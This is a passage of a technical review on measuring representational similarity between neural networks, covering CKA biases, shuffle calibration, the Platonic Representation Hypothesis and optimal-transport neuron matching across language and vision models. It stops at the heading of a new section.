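*Shuffled-input calibration* works with any measure. Gröger and colleagues randomly reorder the rows of one representation, so that they no longer correspond to the same inputs as the other's rows, and recompute the score. They recommend repeating this at least 200 times. If s is the real score and τ is the 95th percentile of all the scores, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. In the Gaussian example, τ is slightly above 0.80, so the measured score of 0.85 becomes almost exactly 0.25, the true similarity.

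Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the texts come in groups, such as several passages from each book, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. Researchers can also use restricted shuffles to test for finer similarities. For example, shuffling only within topics keeps any similarity due to topic in the baseline, so a real score above it requires the two models' representations to be similar in some finer way.

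### Do larger models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge on one representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one model learns from images and another from text. This Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a good test case for these corrections because more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties raise uncorrected scores. For Gaussian activations on 1,024 inputs, the chance score between a vision model and a language model is 0.50 if both have 1,024 neurons per layer. It rises to 0.67 if the language model has 8,192 instead.

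Deeper models can score higher because researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which tends to rise with the number of pairs. In tests on stacks of random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not fully remove this rise. They instead apply the same shuffle to every layer, take the maximum over all pairs, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from repeated shuffles.

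They then repeated the analysis of Huh and colleagues on 1,024 captioned images, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They also measured *nearest-neighbour overlap*, the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for k = 10. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs.

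| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Gaussian CKA with a very small bandwidth, which depends on exact distances between near neighbours, was indistinguishable from chance for most model pairs. Yet all 204 pairs were more similar than chance by both linear CKA and nearest neighbours. Calibration weakened the evidence that this similarity grows with capability, though for linear CKA the two still had a correlation of 0.45.

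Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration may have caused the loss. The maximum score and the highest chance score can come from different pairs of layers. In an invented example, a small model has a maximum score of 0.40, from a pair with a chance score of 0.10, but the highest chance score in its grid is 0.30. A larger model has a maximum of 0.50, from a pair with a chance score of 0.12, but the highest chance score in its grid is 0.45. Calibrating against the highest chance score gives the small model (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.14 and the large one (0.50 − 0.45)/0.55 = 0.09. Calibrating each maximum against the chance score of its own pair gives 0.33 and 0.43, which reverses the order.

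This seems to happen in practice. For the first generation of LLaMA language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, calibrating CKA did not change the sign of the trend. Calibrating the maximum is a valid way to test whether any pair of layers is more similar than chance, but it appears to be a poor way to compare how similar different models are.

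Debiased CKA should avoid the problem because its chance score is zero for every pair of layers. Shuffled scores fluctuate by about 0.0014 per pair, so calibration should subtract very little. Yet in the table, the trend in debiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Such a small subtraction could remove the trend if the models' debiased scores differed only slightly. Otherwise, something besides width and depth removed it. It is still an open question whether models converge in their overall geometry.

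CKA can also fall when every input keeps the same neighbours. Suppose a squared distance of D between two inputs in one model becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in another, where t is a positive constant. This function always increases with D, so every input keeps its neighbours in the same order, but it compresses the large distances, which lowers CKA. Shi and colleagues derive this relation for two idealised models that learn from the same pairs of related inputs with different training objectives. In their analysis, more data makes the order of the distances match across the two models, but CKA stays below 1.

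Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison from 1,024 to one million image–text pairs. With a small fixed number of neighbours, k, the tendency of more capable language models to align better with vision became much weaker. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 percent of 1,024 inputs but only the closest 0.001 percent of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Shi and colleagues report that overlap stays nearly stable if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The weaker result with a million pairs is therefore at least partly due to the stricter test, though it also means that the shared structure is fairly coarse.

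*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the choice between local and global measures obscures the distinction between the relations among inputs and the distances themselves. It tests relations on a global scale with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and finds convergence there too. But the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of those that vision and language models share, so the tree adds little evidence about global structure.

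### A few extreme inputs

Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 and 2023 that CKA is sensitive to moving the activations of a subset of inputs. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari's group could raise or lower the score arbitrarily without changing what the network does. This is possible because a network's answer often depends only on which side of a boundary an input's activations lie on. Moving them further from the boundary, or parallel to it, changes many distances between activations but not the answer.

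A single text with unusually large activations can greatly change CKA. In an invented example, two unrelated networks process 1,000 texts and have a CKA of 0.10 by chance. If one text, perhaps a garbled one, produces activations 20 times as large as usual in both networks, its diagonal entry in each Gram matrix is about 400 times the typical one. The square of that entry exceeds the squares of all the other entries combined, and CKA rises to about 0.9. If two networks were identical except that the text was extreme in only one of them, their CKA would fall from 1 towards 0.01 as those activations grew.

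Shuffling does not help here, because the extreme text in one network then almost always lines up with an ordinary text in the other. The shuffled scores are therefore close to zero, and the score of 0.9 looks highly significant. Debiasing works better because it discards the diagonal of each kernel matrix, which lowers the score to about zero. But two extreme texts with similar activations would raise the debiased score to about 0.9 again, because their similarity to each other lies off the diagonal.

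A few dominant inputs and one large principal direction can largely determine the score even in trained networks that nobody has manipulated. They produce the bright blocks in heatmaps of image classifiers, for example. One way to check for this is to recompute the score without the 1 percent of inputs furthest from the mean, and again without the largest principal direction of each layer. If the score drops sharply, it mostly reflected what was removed. The large direction may still be meaningful, perhaps because it separates two classes, so the original score is worth reporting too.

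### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations in almost any network, trained or not. Inputs that have similar activations in one network therefore tend to have similar activations in another, even if the two networks have learned nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues tested this by sending the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks. Plain CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Calibrated CKA cannot stay at zero for all inputs, though. Suppose the inputs vary equally along m independent directions and each network multiplies them by a random matrix to produce p neurons. Repeating the counting argument with the m directions in place of the n inputs shows that CKA is about p/(m + p), even with unlimited data. For 4,096 neurons, it is 0.04 if m is 100,000 but 0.998 if m is 10, because a wide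 random layer preserves nearly all the distances between inputs that vary along only a few directions. Calibration does not remove this agreement, because shuffling the inputs destroys it.

It is real, in the sense that the two networks do arrange the inputs alike. It just isn't evidence about learning. Cui, Kumar, Marttinen and Kaski proposed a correction in 2022 that uses regression to remove the similarity structure of the inputs before comparing the networks. In its simplest form, one computes a Gram matrix for the raw inputs, subtracts from each network's centred Gram matrix the part that is proportional to it, and takes the cosine between what remains. If a and b are the CKA of each network with the inputs and c is the CKA between the networks, the corrected score is

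(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For two networks with a CKA of 0.80 that each score 0.85 with the inputs, it is only 0.28.

Correcting a score for similarity between the inputs requires a way to measure that similarity. Pixels are an obvious choice for photographs, but texts have no equivalent. If the researcher counts shared words, the correction will also remove some of the similarity in how the networks represent topics, since texts on the same topic share vocabulary. Comparing the networks before training is a simpler control. If two untrained networks already score 0.7, a score of 0.8 after training is little evidence of what they learned.

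### Rescaled and copied neurons

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA near zero. Many networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each neuron, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels this change, so the network's output stays the same for every input.

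Take two copies of a network with a layer of p uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. Scale up the first neuron by c in one copy and the second neuron by c in the other. Linear CKA between the copies is then

(2c² + p − 2) / (c⁴ + p − 1)

With 4,096 neurons, this is 0.30 for c = 10, 0.03 for c = 20 and 0.0002 for c = 100. Copying a neuron has a similar effect. Replacing one neuron with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original's outgoing weight, leaves the network's function unchanged, but the copies contribute as much to the Gram matrix as the original neuron scaled up by 10.

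Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, ask what two networks must share once these freedoms are discounted. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one into the other, and strongly aligned if individual neurons match. In a ReLU network, matched neurons may differ in scale, and duplicate neurons count only once. Their main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer of one network has its own counterpart in the other.

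The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU function at zero. As the inputs vary, each used neuron creates a sharp bend in the next layer's input where the neuron switches on or off. A linear map can stretch or rotate activations, but it can't create or remove a bend. If the two networks are linearly related both before and after the ReLU, their bends must coincide, so the neurons that create them must match. A harder task requires more used neurons. If it requires at least m in a layer of d neurons, at least m/d of the layer must match.

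In a second group of theorems, weak alignment at the final layer extends back to all earlier layers when the networks are minimal solutions to a hard enough task. Yamins and Nayebi infer that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks. This may hold for the choice between linear maps and neuron matching, but it cannot extend to plain CKA, because rescaling a neuron can change the CKA score while leaving both kinds of alignment intact. The theorems also assume that the networks have few spare neurons, which is doubtful for large models, and the argument does not apply to a transformer's residual stream.

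Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits how far scales can drift in ordinary training because it penalises neurons with very small incoming weights and very large outgoing ones. Shi and colleagues study this in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them without any non-linear step. Under idealised gradient descent without weight decay, two runs keep some of the imbalance they started with, so their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive. Weight decay removes the imbalance, and all distances become the same in both runs as the amount of data grows. Several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, so it shows what can happen but is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

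A researcher can test whether the scale of individual neurons affects a CKA score by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation and recomputing CKA. This undoes any rescaling of single neurons, but not the effect of duplicating them. It also removes differences in scale between neurons, which Kornblith and colleagues considered informative, and gives barely active neurons the same weight as the rest. If the two scores differ greatly, it is worth looking at individual neurons.

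### Transport scores and held-out inputs

A shortage of inputs inflates neuron-matching scores much less than CKA scores. On 1,000 inputs, the correlation between two unrelated neurons has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the highest correlation among 4,096 candidates is about 0.11. Two unrelated layers can therefore have an average matched correlation of up to about 0.11, whereas CKA gives 0.80. With only 100 inputs, this upper limit on the matched correlation rises to about 0.35.

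Adding a rotation, as MOT+R does, makes the problem much worse because a rotation has many adjustable parameters. Gröger and colleagues found that the Procrustes score, which comes from fitting such a rotation, rises with width for unrelated data, much as CKA does.

Testing the fitted plan or rotation on new inputs removes this kind of inflation. A match that arose by chance on the fitting inputs has an expected correlation of zero on new ones. Shah and Khosla's reconstruction score is computed on held-out inputs, so it avoids this inflation. It also avoids inflation from the choice of layers, because MOT computes its layer plan from the fitting inputs only.

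Plain CKA has no fitted parameters, so using held-out inputs does not reduce its bias. The bias depends on the number of inputs scored, so computing CKA on only a held-out fifth of the data increases the bias. Held-out inputs do help when a researcher picks the best pair of layers on one set of inputs and reports that pair's debiased CKA on another.

| Distortion | Linear CKA | Neuron matching by correlation | Do held-out inputs remove it? |
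|---|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, many neurons | Large rise | Small rise, larger with a fitted rotation | Yes for matching, no for plain CKA |
| Reporting the best pair of layers | Rise | Rise | Yes |
| Extreme inputs | Rise or fall | Rise or fall | Not reliably |
| Similarity in the inputs | Rise | Rise | No |
| Rescaled neurons | Rise or fall | None | No |
| Copied neurons | Rise or fall | Usually a fall | No |

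A single extreme input can affect matching by determining the correlation between two neurons. If a garbled text excites both strongly, their correlation will be nearly 1 however they respond to ordinary texts. The held-out score will reveal the false match if only the fitting set contains such inputs, but not if both sets do.

Rescaling has no effect on matching by correlation, but it does affect MOT+R, whose rotation favours large neurons.

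Copying a neuron can lower the optimal transport score because every neuron in a layer has the same mass. Suppose one layer has a topic neuron and a form neuron, which are uncorrelated, and the other has three copies of the topic neuron and one form neuron. The topic neuron in the first layer has a mass of 1/2, enough to match only two of the three copies. The third copy has to be matched to the form neuron, with a correlation of 0, so the score is 0.75 even though both layers contain the same information. Partial matching can avoid this by leaving the extra copy unmatched.

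### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a similarity score only if the following accompany it:

- The number of inputs, the number of neurons and the effective dimension of each layer, along with the pooling rule and the point in the layer where the recording took place.
- The estimator. Debiased linear CKA is a sensible default, and a plain CKA score needs the average score for shuffled inputs beside it.
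- The number of shuffles, and whether they kept groups of related inputs together.
- How the researcher chose the layers. If the result is a maximum over a grid, scores at a few depths fixed in advance should appear next to it.
- The score without the most extreme 1 percent of inputs, and without each layer's largest principal direction.
- The score for untrained networks of the same architectures on the same inputs.
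- The score after giving every neuron the same variance.
- For nearest-neighbour overlap, both k and its ratio to the number of inputs.
- For optimal transport, the solver, any value of ε or s, the held-out score, and the held-out score of a shuffled plan.

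## Measurements on trained models of different depth and family

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues made CKA heatmaps of image classifiers. The heatmaps suggested that added layers fit between existing ones, until a network is so deep that it mostly repeats its last layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, rising when the depth doubled and falling beyond that.

Wider networks were more similar to each other, with CKA approaching 1, and early layers reached high scores at smaller widths than late layers. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because plain CKA rises with width even for unrelated layers. But that artefact would also make a narrow network look more similar to the widest network than to another narrow one, and Kornblith and colleagues generally found the opposite. They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar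 photographs in 100 classes. The two groups had similar early layers but different late ones, and both were much less similar to untrained networks.

These classifiers were close relatives. Language models from different companies differ in training text, vocabulary, width and depth all at once.

### Neuron matching between language models

Shah and Khosla ran MOT on four language models, two from Meta's Llama-3.2 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, using 2,552 prompts from a sentence-similarity benchmark. The table shows how well the second model's activations reconstruct the first's on held-out prompts under MOT and three alternatives: greedy matching, MOT's layer plan with its rows randomly shuffled, and MOT's plan reduced to each layer's most heavily weighted partner. All four methods match neurons by optimal transport and differ only in which layers they use.

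| First model (layers) | Second model (layers) | MOT | Greedy | Shuffled plan | One partner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (16) | Llama 3B (28) | 0.558 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Qwen 3B (36) | 0.510 | 0.477 | 0.494 | 0.467 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Llama 1B (16) | 0.522 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 0.5B (24) | Llama 3B (28) | 0.531 | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.498 |
| Llama 1B (16) | Qwen 3B (36) | 0.432 | 0.380 | 0.411 | 0.345 |
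| Llama 3B (28) | Qwen 3B (36) | 0.383 | 0.346 | 0.374 | 0.338 |

MOT beats greedy matching in all six pairs, by 0.007 to 0.053. Shah and Khosla attribute this to MOT matching all layers consistently and being able to blend several layers of one model to reconstruct a layer of the other. The last column shows that when each layer may use only one partner, MOT's choice does worse than the greedy choice in every pair, so its advantage depends on blending.

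Averaging several imperfect predictions usually helps because their errors partly cancel. If two predictions each correlate at 0.50 with a neuron's activations and at 0.70 with each other, their average correlates at 0.54 with the activations. The gain from blending, which is the difference between MOT and its one-partner version, tends to grow with the number of layers available. It is smallest (0.020) when the 24 layers of Qwen 0.5B are predicted from the 16 layers of Llama 1B, and largest (0.087) when the 16 layers of Llama 1B are predicted from the 36 layers of Qwen 3B. The comparison does not include a greedy method that averages its two or three best layers, which might do as well as MOT.

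Shuffling the layer plan lowers the score by only 0.009 to 0.048, so 91 to 98 percent of the score remains when MOT reconstructs each layer from layers assigned at random. The shuffled plan scores higher than greedy matching in four of the six pairs, probably because it still blends layers. In the comparison between human brains, shuffling the regions removed 40 to 45 percent of the score.

Shah and Khosla expected the shuffled plan to do fairly well because it keeps the best neuron plan for every pair of layers. The residual stream probably helps too. Its contents at layer 5 are still part of the sum at layer 20, so a neuron plan fitted to the wrong layer can recover much of the same signal.

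The transport plans are nevertheless close to diagonal. On the scale where MOT's plans between human brains scored a perfect 1.00, a plan that ignored depth would score about 0.65. MOT scored 0.93 and 0.96 for pairs of models within a family and 0.83 to 0.86 for pairs across families. Greedy matching scored 0.67 or less for four of the six pairs.

A diagonal plan can occur alongside a small reconstruction gap because optimal transport returns the best plan even when it is only slightly better than the alternatives. A small but consistent advantage for matching layers at similar depths is enough to produce a diagonal. The plans are therefore evidence that the two families share a rough order of layers, but the reconstruction scores show that this order makes little difference to how well one model predicts the other. The smallest gap, 0.009, may be noise, since the published scores don't include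 the spread across random splits.

Matching single neurons also misses much of what these models share. Linear regression between greedily chosen layers scored 0.694 to 0.848 at reconstructing held-out activations, compared with 0.383 to 0.558 for MOT. The two methods scored about the same between brains. The gap between models is consistent with the view that residual streams hold similar information along different axes. For one pair, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B, Shah and Khosla also tried MOT+R, which adds fitted rotations. It scored nearly 0.5 with a tenth of Llama's neurons, compared with 0.522 for plain MOT with all of them.

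### Vision transformers with and without rotations

Shah and Khosla tested rotations more fully on two families of vision transformer, using 20,000 photographs. DINOv2 models learn to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, and ViT-MAE models learn to fill in missing patches. The table shows five of the ten pairs. The last two columns score the layer plan on the same scale as above, where 1 is a perfect diagonal.

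| Pair | MOT | Shuffled plan | Greedy | MOT+R | Greedy with rotation | Diagonal, MOT | Diagonal, MOT+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small, ViT-MAE Base | 0.289 | 0.259 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 Small, DINOv2 Giant | 0.466 | 0.385 | 0.433 | 0.790 | 0.418 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| ViT-MAE Base, DINOv2 Large | 0.577 | 0.394 | 0.624 | 0.732 | 0.283 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ViT-MAE Base, DINOv2 Giant | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.580 | 0.293 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
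| ViT-MAE Base, ViT-MAE Huge | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.417 | 0.788 | 0.571 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Without rotations, MOT scored higher than greedy matching in five of the ten pairs and lower in the other five. It scored higher than its own shuffled plan in all ten pairs, by 0.005 to 0.183, so the choice of layer generally matters more here than in the language models. The scores are erratic, though. Pairing ViT-MAE Base with DINOv2 Giant instead of DINOv2 Large lowers the score from 0.577 to 0.202.

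MOT trails greedy matching by the most, 0.149 against 0.417, on ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge, two models of the same family. Greedy matching scored 0.50 on the diagonal scale for this pair, the value that results when every layer of Base is matched to the same layer of Huge, either its first or its last. If that happened here, that one layer predicted every layer of Base better than any other layer of Huge did. MOT could not match all of Base to it because the fixed totals give every layer of Huge equal weight, including those that predict poorly.

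With rotations, MOT+R outperformed greedy matching in all ten comparisons, by 0.074 to 0.449, partly because the greedy baseline was weak. Greedy matching with rotations scored 0.50 on the diagonal scale for all ten pairs, so it probably matched every layer to the same end layer. In three pairs it also did worse than greedy matching without rotations, although a rotation should make the fit easier. One likely cause is the squared error that MOT+R uses to compare layers, which depends on the size of the activations. A layer with unusually large or small activations can then give the lowest error for every layer.

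Blending explains little of the result this time. With only the most heavily weighted partner in MOT+R's plan kept, the score changed by at most 0.07 and still beat greedy matching's in all ten pairs, so the joint plan chose better layers than greedy matching did. Shah and Khosla did not run the shuffled control with rotations, so it is unknown how much better those layers were than randomly chosen ones.

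They also describe the rotated plans as showing consistently clear layer order. Rotations raised the diagonal scores of the two pairs whose plain plans looked almost random, from 0.60 and 0.68 to 0.91 and 0.83, but made the diagonal less exact in six of the other eight pairs. Rotations improved the reconstruction in every pair, which supports the idea that the models share information along different axes.

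### Similarity between language model families

Measures that don't depend on the axes of activation space avoid the need to match neurons. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used nearest-neighbour overlap to compare 24 language models from five companies and institutes, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 texts from the web, took the last token's activations at the end of every layer, and compared each text's ten nearest neighbours between layers. The overlap expected by chance was about 0.005.

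The resulting heatmaps had a diagonal band for every pair of models, and Wolfram and Schein report that every band was statistically significant. Layers at different depths of one model had less in common than layers at corresponding depths of two models. The difference between depths rules out the simplest explanation, that some texts are so alike that any layer would group them together, because then the neighbours would stay the same throughout a model.

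For example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours of a text about ice climbing. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but none of Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 were among its ten at layer 10. The neighbours at the earlier layers had little to do with climbing. Many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may have dominated the activations because Wolfram and Schein used only the last token. Close agreement between two models can therefore reflect a superficial property rather than the concept a researcher has in mind.

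*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) instead used inputs built around individual words. It compared 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and 16 to 64 layers. In one set of comparisons, the inputs were 100 Wikipedia passages containing the same word, such as "belief" or "carpet", and the representation was that word's activations in each passage. This tests whether two models represent variation in a word's use similarly. The other set placed 100 different words in the same sentence, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of" followed by the word, to test whether the models represent the relationships between words similarly.

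With so few inputs, plain CKA would give two unrelated random layers of 4,096 neurons a score of 0.98. Hu and colleagues used debiased CKA, whose chance scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.014. At matching relative depth, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 from the first layers to the last on both kinds of input, with a modest drop near the end. Pairs from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, scored about as high as the rest.

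Shared origins could raise some of the other scores. Mistral AI made the three Ministral models in the set by shrinking one larger model and training the smaller versions to imitate it, and the six Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order. Comparisons between families are therefore better evidence.

Hu and colleagues used two controls to test whether the models agree only on surface statistics. In the first, they pooled the words of their sentence templates and reassigned them to positions at random, which keeps the tokens but destroys the meaning of the context. In the second, they compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers based on which words occur near it. Similarity between language models on normal sentences was higher than in either control, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The reported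 effect size means that a randomly chosen score from normal sentences exceeded a randomly chosen control score at least 91 percent of the time.

The first control is more informative because it compares the same models and changes only the context. The second is harder to interpret, since a language model might resemble Word2Vec less only because Word2Vec is much weaker. High overall similarity also does not show that individual concepts correspond, and matches between concepts are often weak across model families.

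Hu and colleagues also measured how context shifts a word's activations. They recorded activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to, for example, category or emotion, then subtracted the neutral activations from the rest. The shifts differed in direction across words, with the largest principal direction accounting for only 7 to 15 percent of the variance. The researchers predicted a new word's shift in Llama by averaging the shifts of other words in Llama, giving more weight to words whose shifts resembled the new word's in Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions were better than those made with shuffled weights, for Ministral and Gemma as well as Llama. Two words that a context shifts in similar ways in one model are therefore somewhat more likely to shift in similar ways in another.

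Hu and colleagues then compared these movements in 16 models with those in Qwen2.5-32B. A model's similarity to Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.779 with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but only at 0.314 with its size. This seems to support the Platonic hypothesis that capable models converge, though five of the 16 models are also from the Qwen family, and Hu and colleagues note that capability may also be a proxy for better training data.

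### Models trained on different languages

Most large language models are trained on overlapping collections of web text, so their representations may be similar because of shared training data. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, reduced this overlap by comparing models each trained on only one language. Their main set was Goldfish, a family of small models with the same architecture but separate vocabularies and training texts. They gave each model translations of the same sentences and computed plain linear CKA for all 36 pairs of nine languages. As a control, they shuffled the sentences on one side so that each sentence was paired with the translation of a different one.

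| Pooling rule | Matched sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted towards later tokens | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Plain average over tokens | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| One row per pair of aligned words | 0.38 | 0.03 |

These scores are for the last layer on FLORES, a standard set of translated sentences, and three other sets gave similar results. After calibration against the shuffled scores, the first row is about 0.73 and the last is 0.36, so by this measure the models' representations are about twice as similar for whole sentences as for the words within them.

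Leaked English text is unlikely to explain the result, because Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1 percent English in the other training sets. Shared names and spellings can't account for all of it, since the Chinese and Arabic models scored 0.64. Sentence length may contribute, because it affects averaged activations and a long sentence usually has a long translation. Shuffling the sentences removes the match in length as well as the match in meaning, so the gap between matched and shuffled scores includes both effects. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would separate the two.

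Similarity fell as the difference in syntax between the languages grew, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across the 36 pairs. English and German scored 0.82. Scores also rose with each increase in training text from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

To check that the shared Goldfish design was not responsible, Zhou and colleagues compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups. Similarity averaged 0.71 across the ten pairs for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. The English model, Pythia, was more similar to a Portuguese model (0.84) and an Italian one (0.82) than to Zh-Pythia (0.70), a Chinese model with the same architecture. In this small sample, similarity depended more on language than on architecture.

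Zhou and colleagues also fitted a map between the models with orthogonal Procrustes, using about 4,000 translated sentences for each pair of Goldfish models. On new sentences, the rotated activations were closest to those of the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without the rotation. A linear map that could also stretch directions had a smaller squared error but found the correct translation less often (81.4 percent), perhaps because stretching changes the angles between the sentences' activations.

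The rotated activations also carried some usable information. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activations for one country, rotated them, and inserted them into the German model while it was completing a sentence about another country's capital. The first country's capital became more probable in 85 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent when they inserted the German model's own activations and about 50 percent for random ones. These figures count any increase, however small, so the German model did not necessarily change its answer in those cases.

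### Photographs and captions

A vision model and a language model have even less in common. Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, compared DINOv2 with MiniLM, a small model that represents sentences, on 1,000 photographs and their captions. The method, called a *functional map*, comes from the comparison of three-dimensional shapes and has three steps:

1. Link each photograph to its 15 nearest neighbours in DINOv2, with stronger links to closer ones, and do the same for the captions in MiniLM.
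2. For each network of links, compute the 50 smoothest patterns over the 1,000 items, meaning those that change least between linked items. Each pattern has an eigenvalue that measures how quickly it changes.
3. Use some known photograph–caption pairs, called anchors, to fit a 50 × 50 matrix that translates patterns over photographs into patterns over captions.

The two lists of eigenvalues were similar, with a typical difference of 0.043 after each list was divided by its largest value. The patterns, however, did not correspond. If each pattern in one model had a single counterpart at the same position in the other, nearly all the weight in each row of the matrix would lie on the diagonal. The average share on the diagonal was below 0.05, compared with 0.02 if the weight were spread evenly. Sarkar concludes that the two models have similarly complex representations but organise them along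 different directions.

The first half of this conclusion is weak evidence of shared content, because shuffling the captions would leave both lists of eigenvalues unchanged. The difference would still be 0.043 if every photograph had the wrong caption. Two unrelated datasets might also give similar lists if the researcher links their items in the same way, a possibility that Sarkar raises but does not test. For nearly identical shapes, the difference is usually below 0.01.

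The second half may overstate the mismatch. Patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues can swap places or mix without importantly changing the representation, and either would move weight off the diagonal. Sarkar also fitted the matrix's 2,500 entries for this test with 50 anchors, which supply exactly 2,500 equations, so the fit can follow noise.

A more direct test is whether the fitted map finds the right caption for a photograph. With 500 anchors, the functional map found the right caption for 4.3 percent of photographs and orthogonal Procrustes for 55.5 percent. But the evaluation covered all 1,000 pairs, apparently including the anchors used to fit the map. Procrustes scored 2.1, 12.1 and 55.5 percent when the anchors made up 2, 10 and 50 percent of the pairs. If it got every anchor right, it matched only about 0.1, 2 and 11 percent of the remaining photographs correctly. Guessing would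 give 0.1 percent. The rotation between monolingual models did far better on new sentences, although it had about eight times as many pairs to learn from.

Sarkar used one vision model and one random choice of anchors, so the exact figures may not generalise. The low scores are consistent with the earlier finding that vision and language models are more similar than chance by CKA, because a modest similarity in overall arrangement can be far too weak to pick one caption out of 1,000.

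### Whether layers match by relative depth

All the studies except those by Zhou and colleagues and by Sarkar compared layers at different depths, and most found at least a rough match between layers at similar relative depths.

| Study and models | Inputs | Measure | Match by relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues, image classifiers | Photographs | Linear CKA | Yes, judged by eye |
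| Wolfram and Schein, 276 pairs of language models | Web texts, last token | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes, in every pair |
| Hu and colleagues, language models | Single words in context | Debiased CKA | Yes, in a broad band |
| Shah and Khosla, six pairs of language models | Sentences, averaged over tokens | MOT | Yes, less exactly across families |
| The same six pairs | The same sentences | Greedy matching by regression or representational similarity analysis | No clear order |
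| Shah and Khosla, ten pairs of vision transformers | Photographs, averaged over patches | MOT without rotations | In eight pairs |

The fifth row is the main exception. Representational similarity analysis is closely related to CKA, yet Shah and Khosla found no order with it in the Llama and Qwen families, where Hu and colleagues found a band along the diagonal. One reason may be that greedy matching keeps only the brightest cell in each row of the heatmap, which can lie well away from the diagonal even when the heatmap shows a broad bright band. The inputs also differed, and an average over a whole sentence may change less from layer to layer than the activations of one word. Nobody has varied the matching method and the inputs separately on the same models.

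Nearest-neighbour overlap may show a clearer diagonal because it ignores the large distances that dominate CKA. Wolfram and Schein note that several earlier comparisons of language models used measures that showed no diagonal.

Most of the controls in these studies do not address depth. Shuffling sentences or scrambling contexts tests whether two models are similar at all, and a pair could pass equally well at every combination of layers. Testing the role of depth requires shuffling the layers or testing the diagonal itself. Shah and Khosla shuffled the layers and found that depth made little difference to reconstruction in language models. Wolfram and Schein tested the diagonal and found a reliable difference in which texts are neighbours.

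Even when two models share the same order of layers, matching layers can sit at different relative depths. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama's 32 is 31 percent of the way through the model, while layer 20 of Gemma's 42 is 48 percent of the way through. The later pair, layers 30 and 40, is at about 94 and 95 percent. A researcher looking for a layer's counterpart should therefore search a wide range around the same relative depth and check how much better the best match is than the layers next to it.

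## Comparing models one concept at a time

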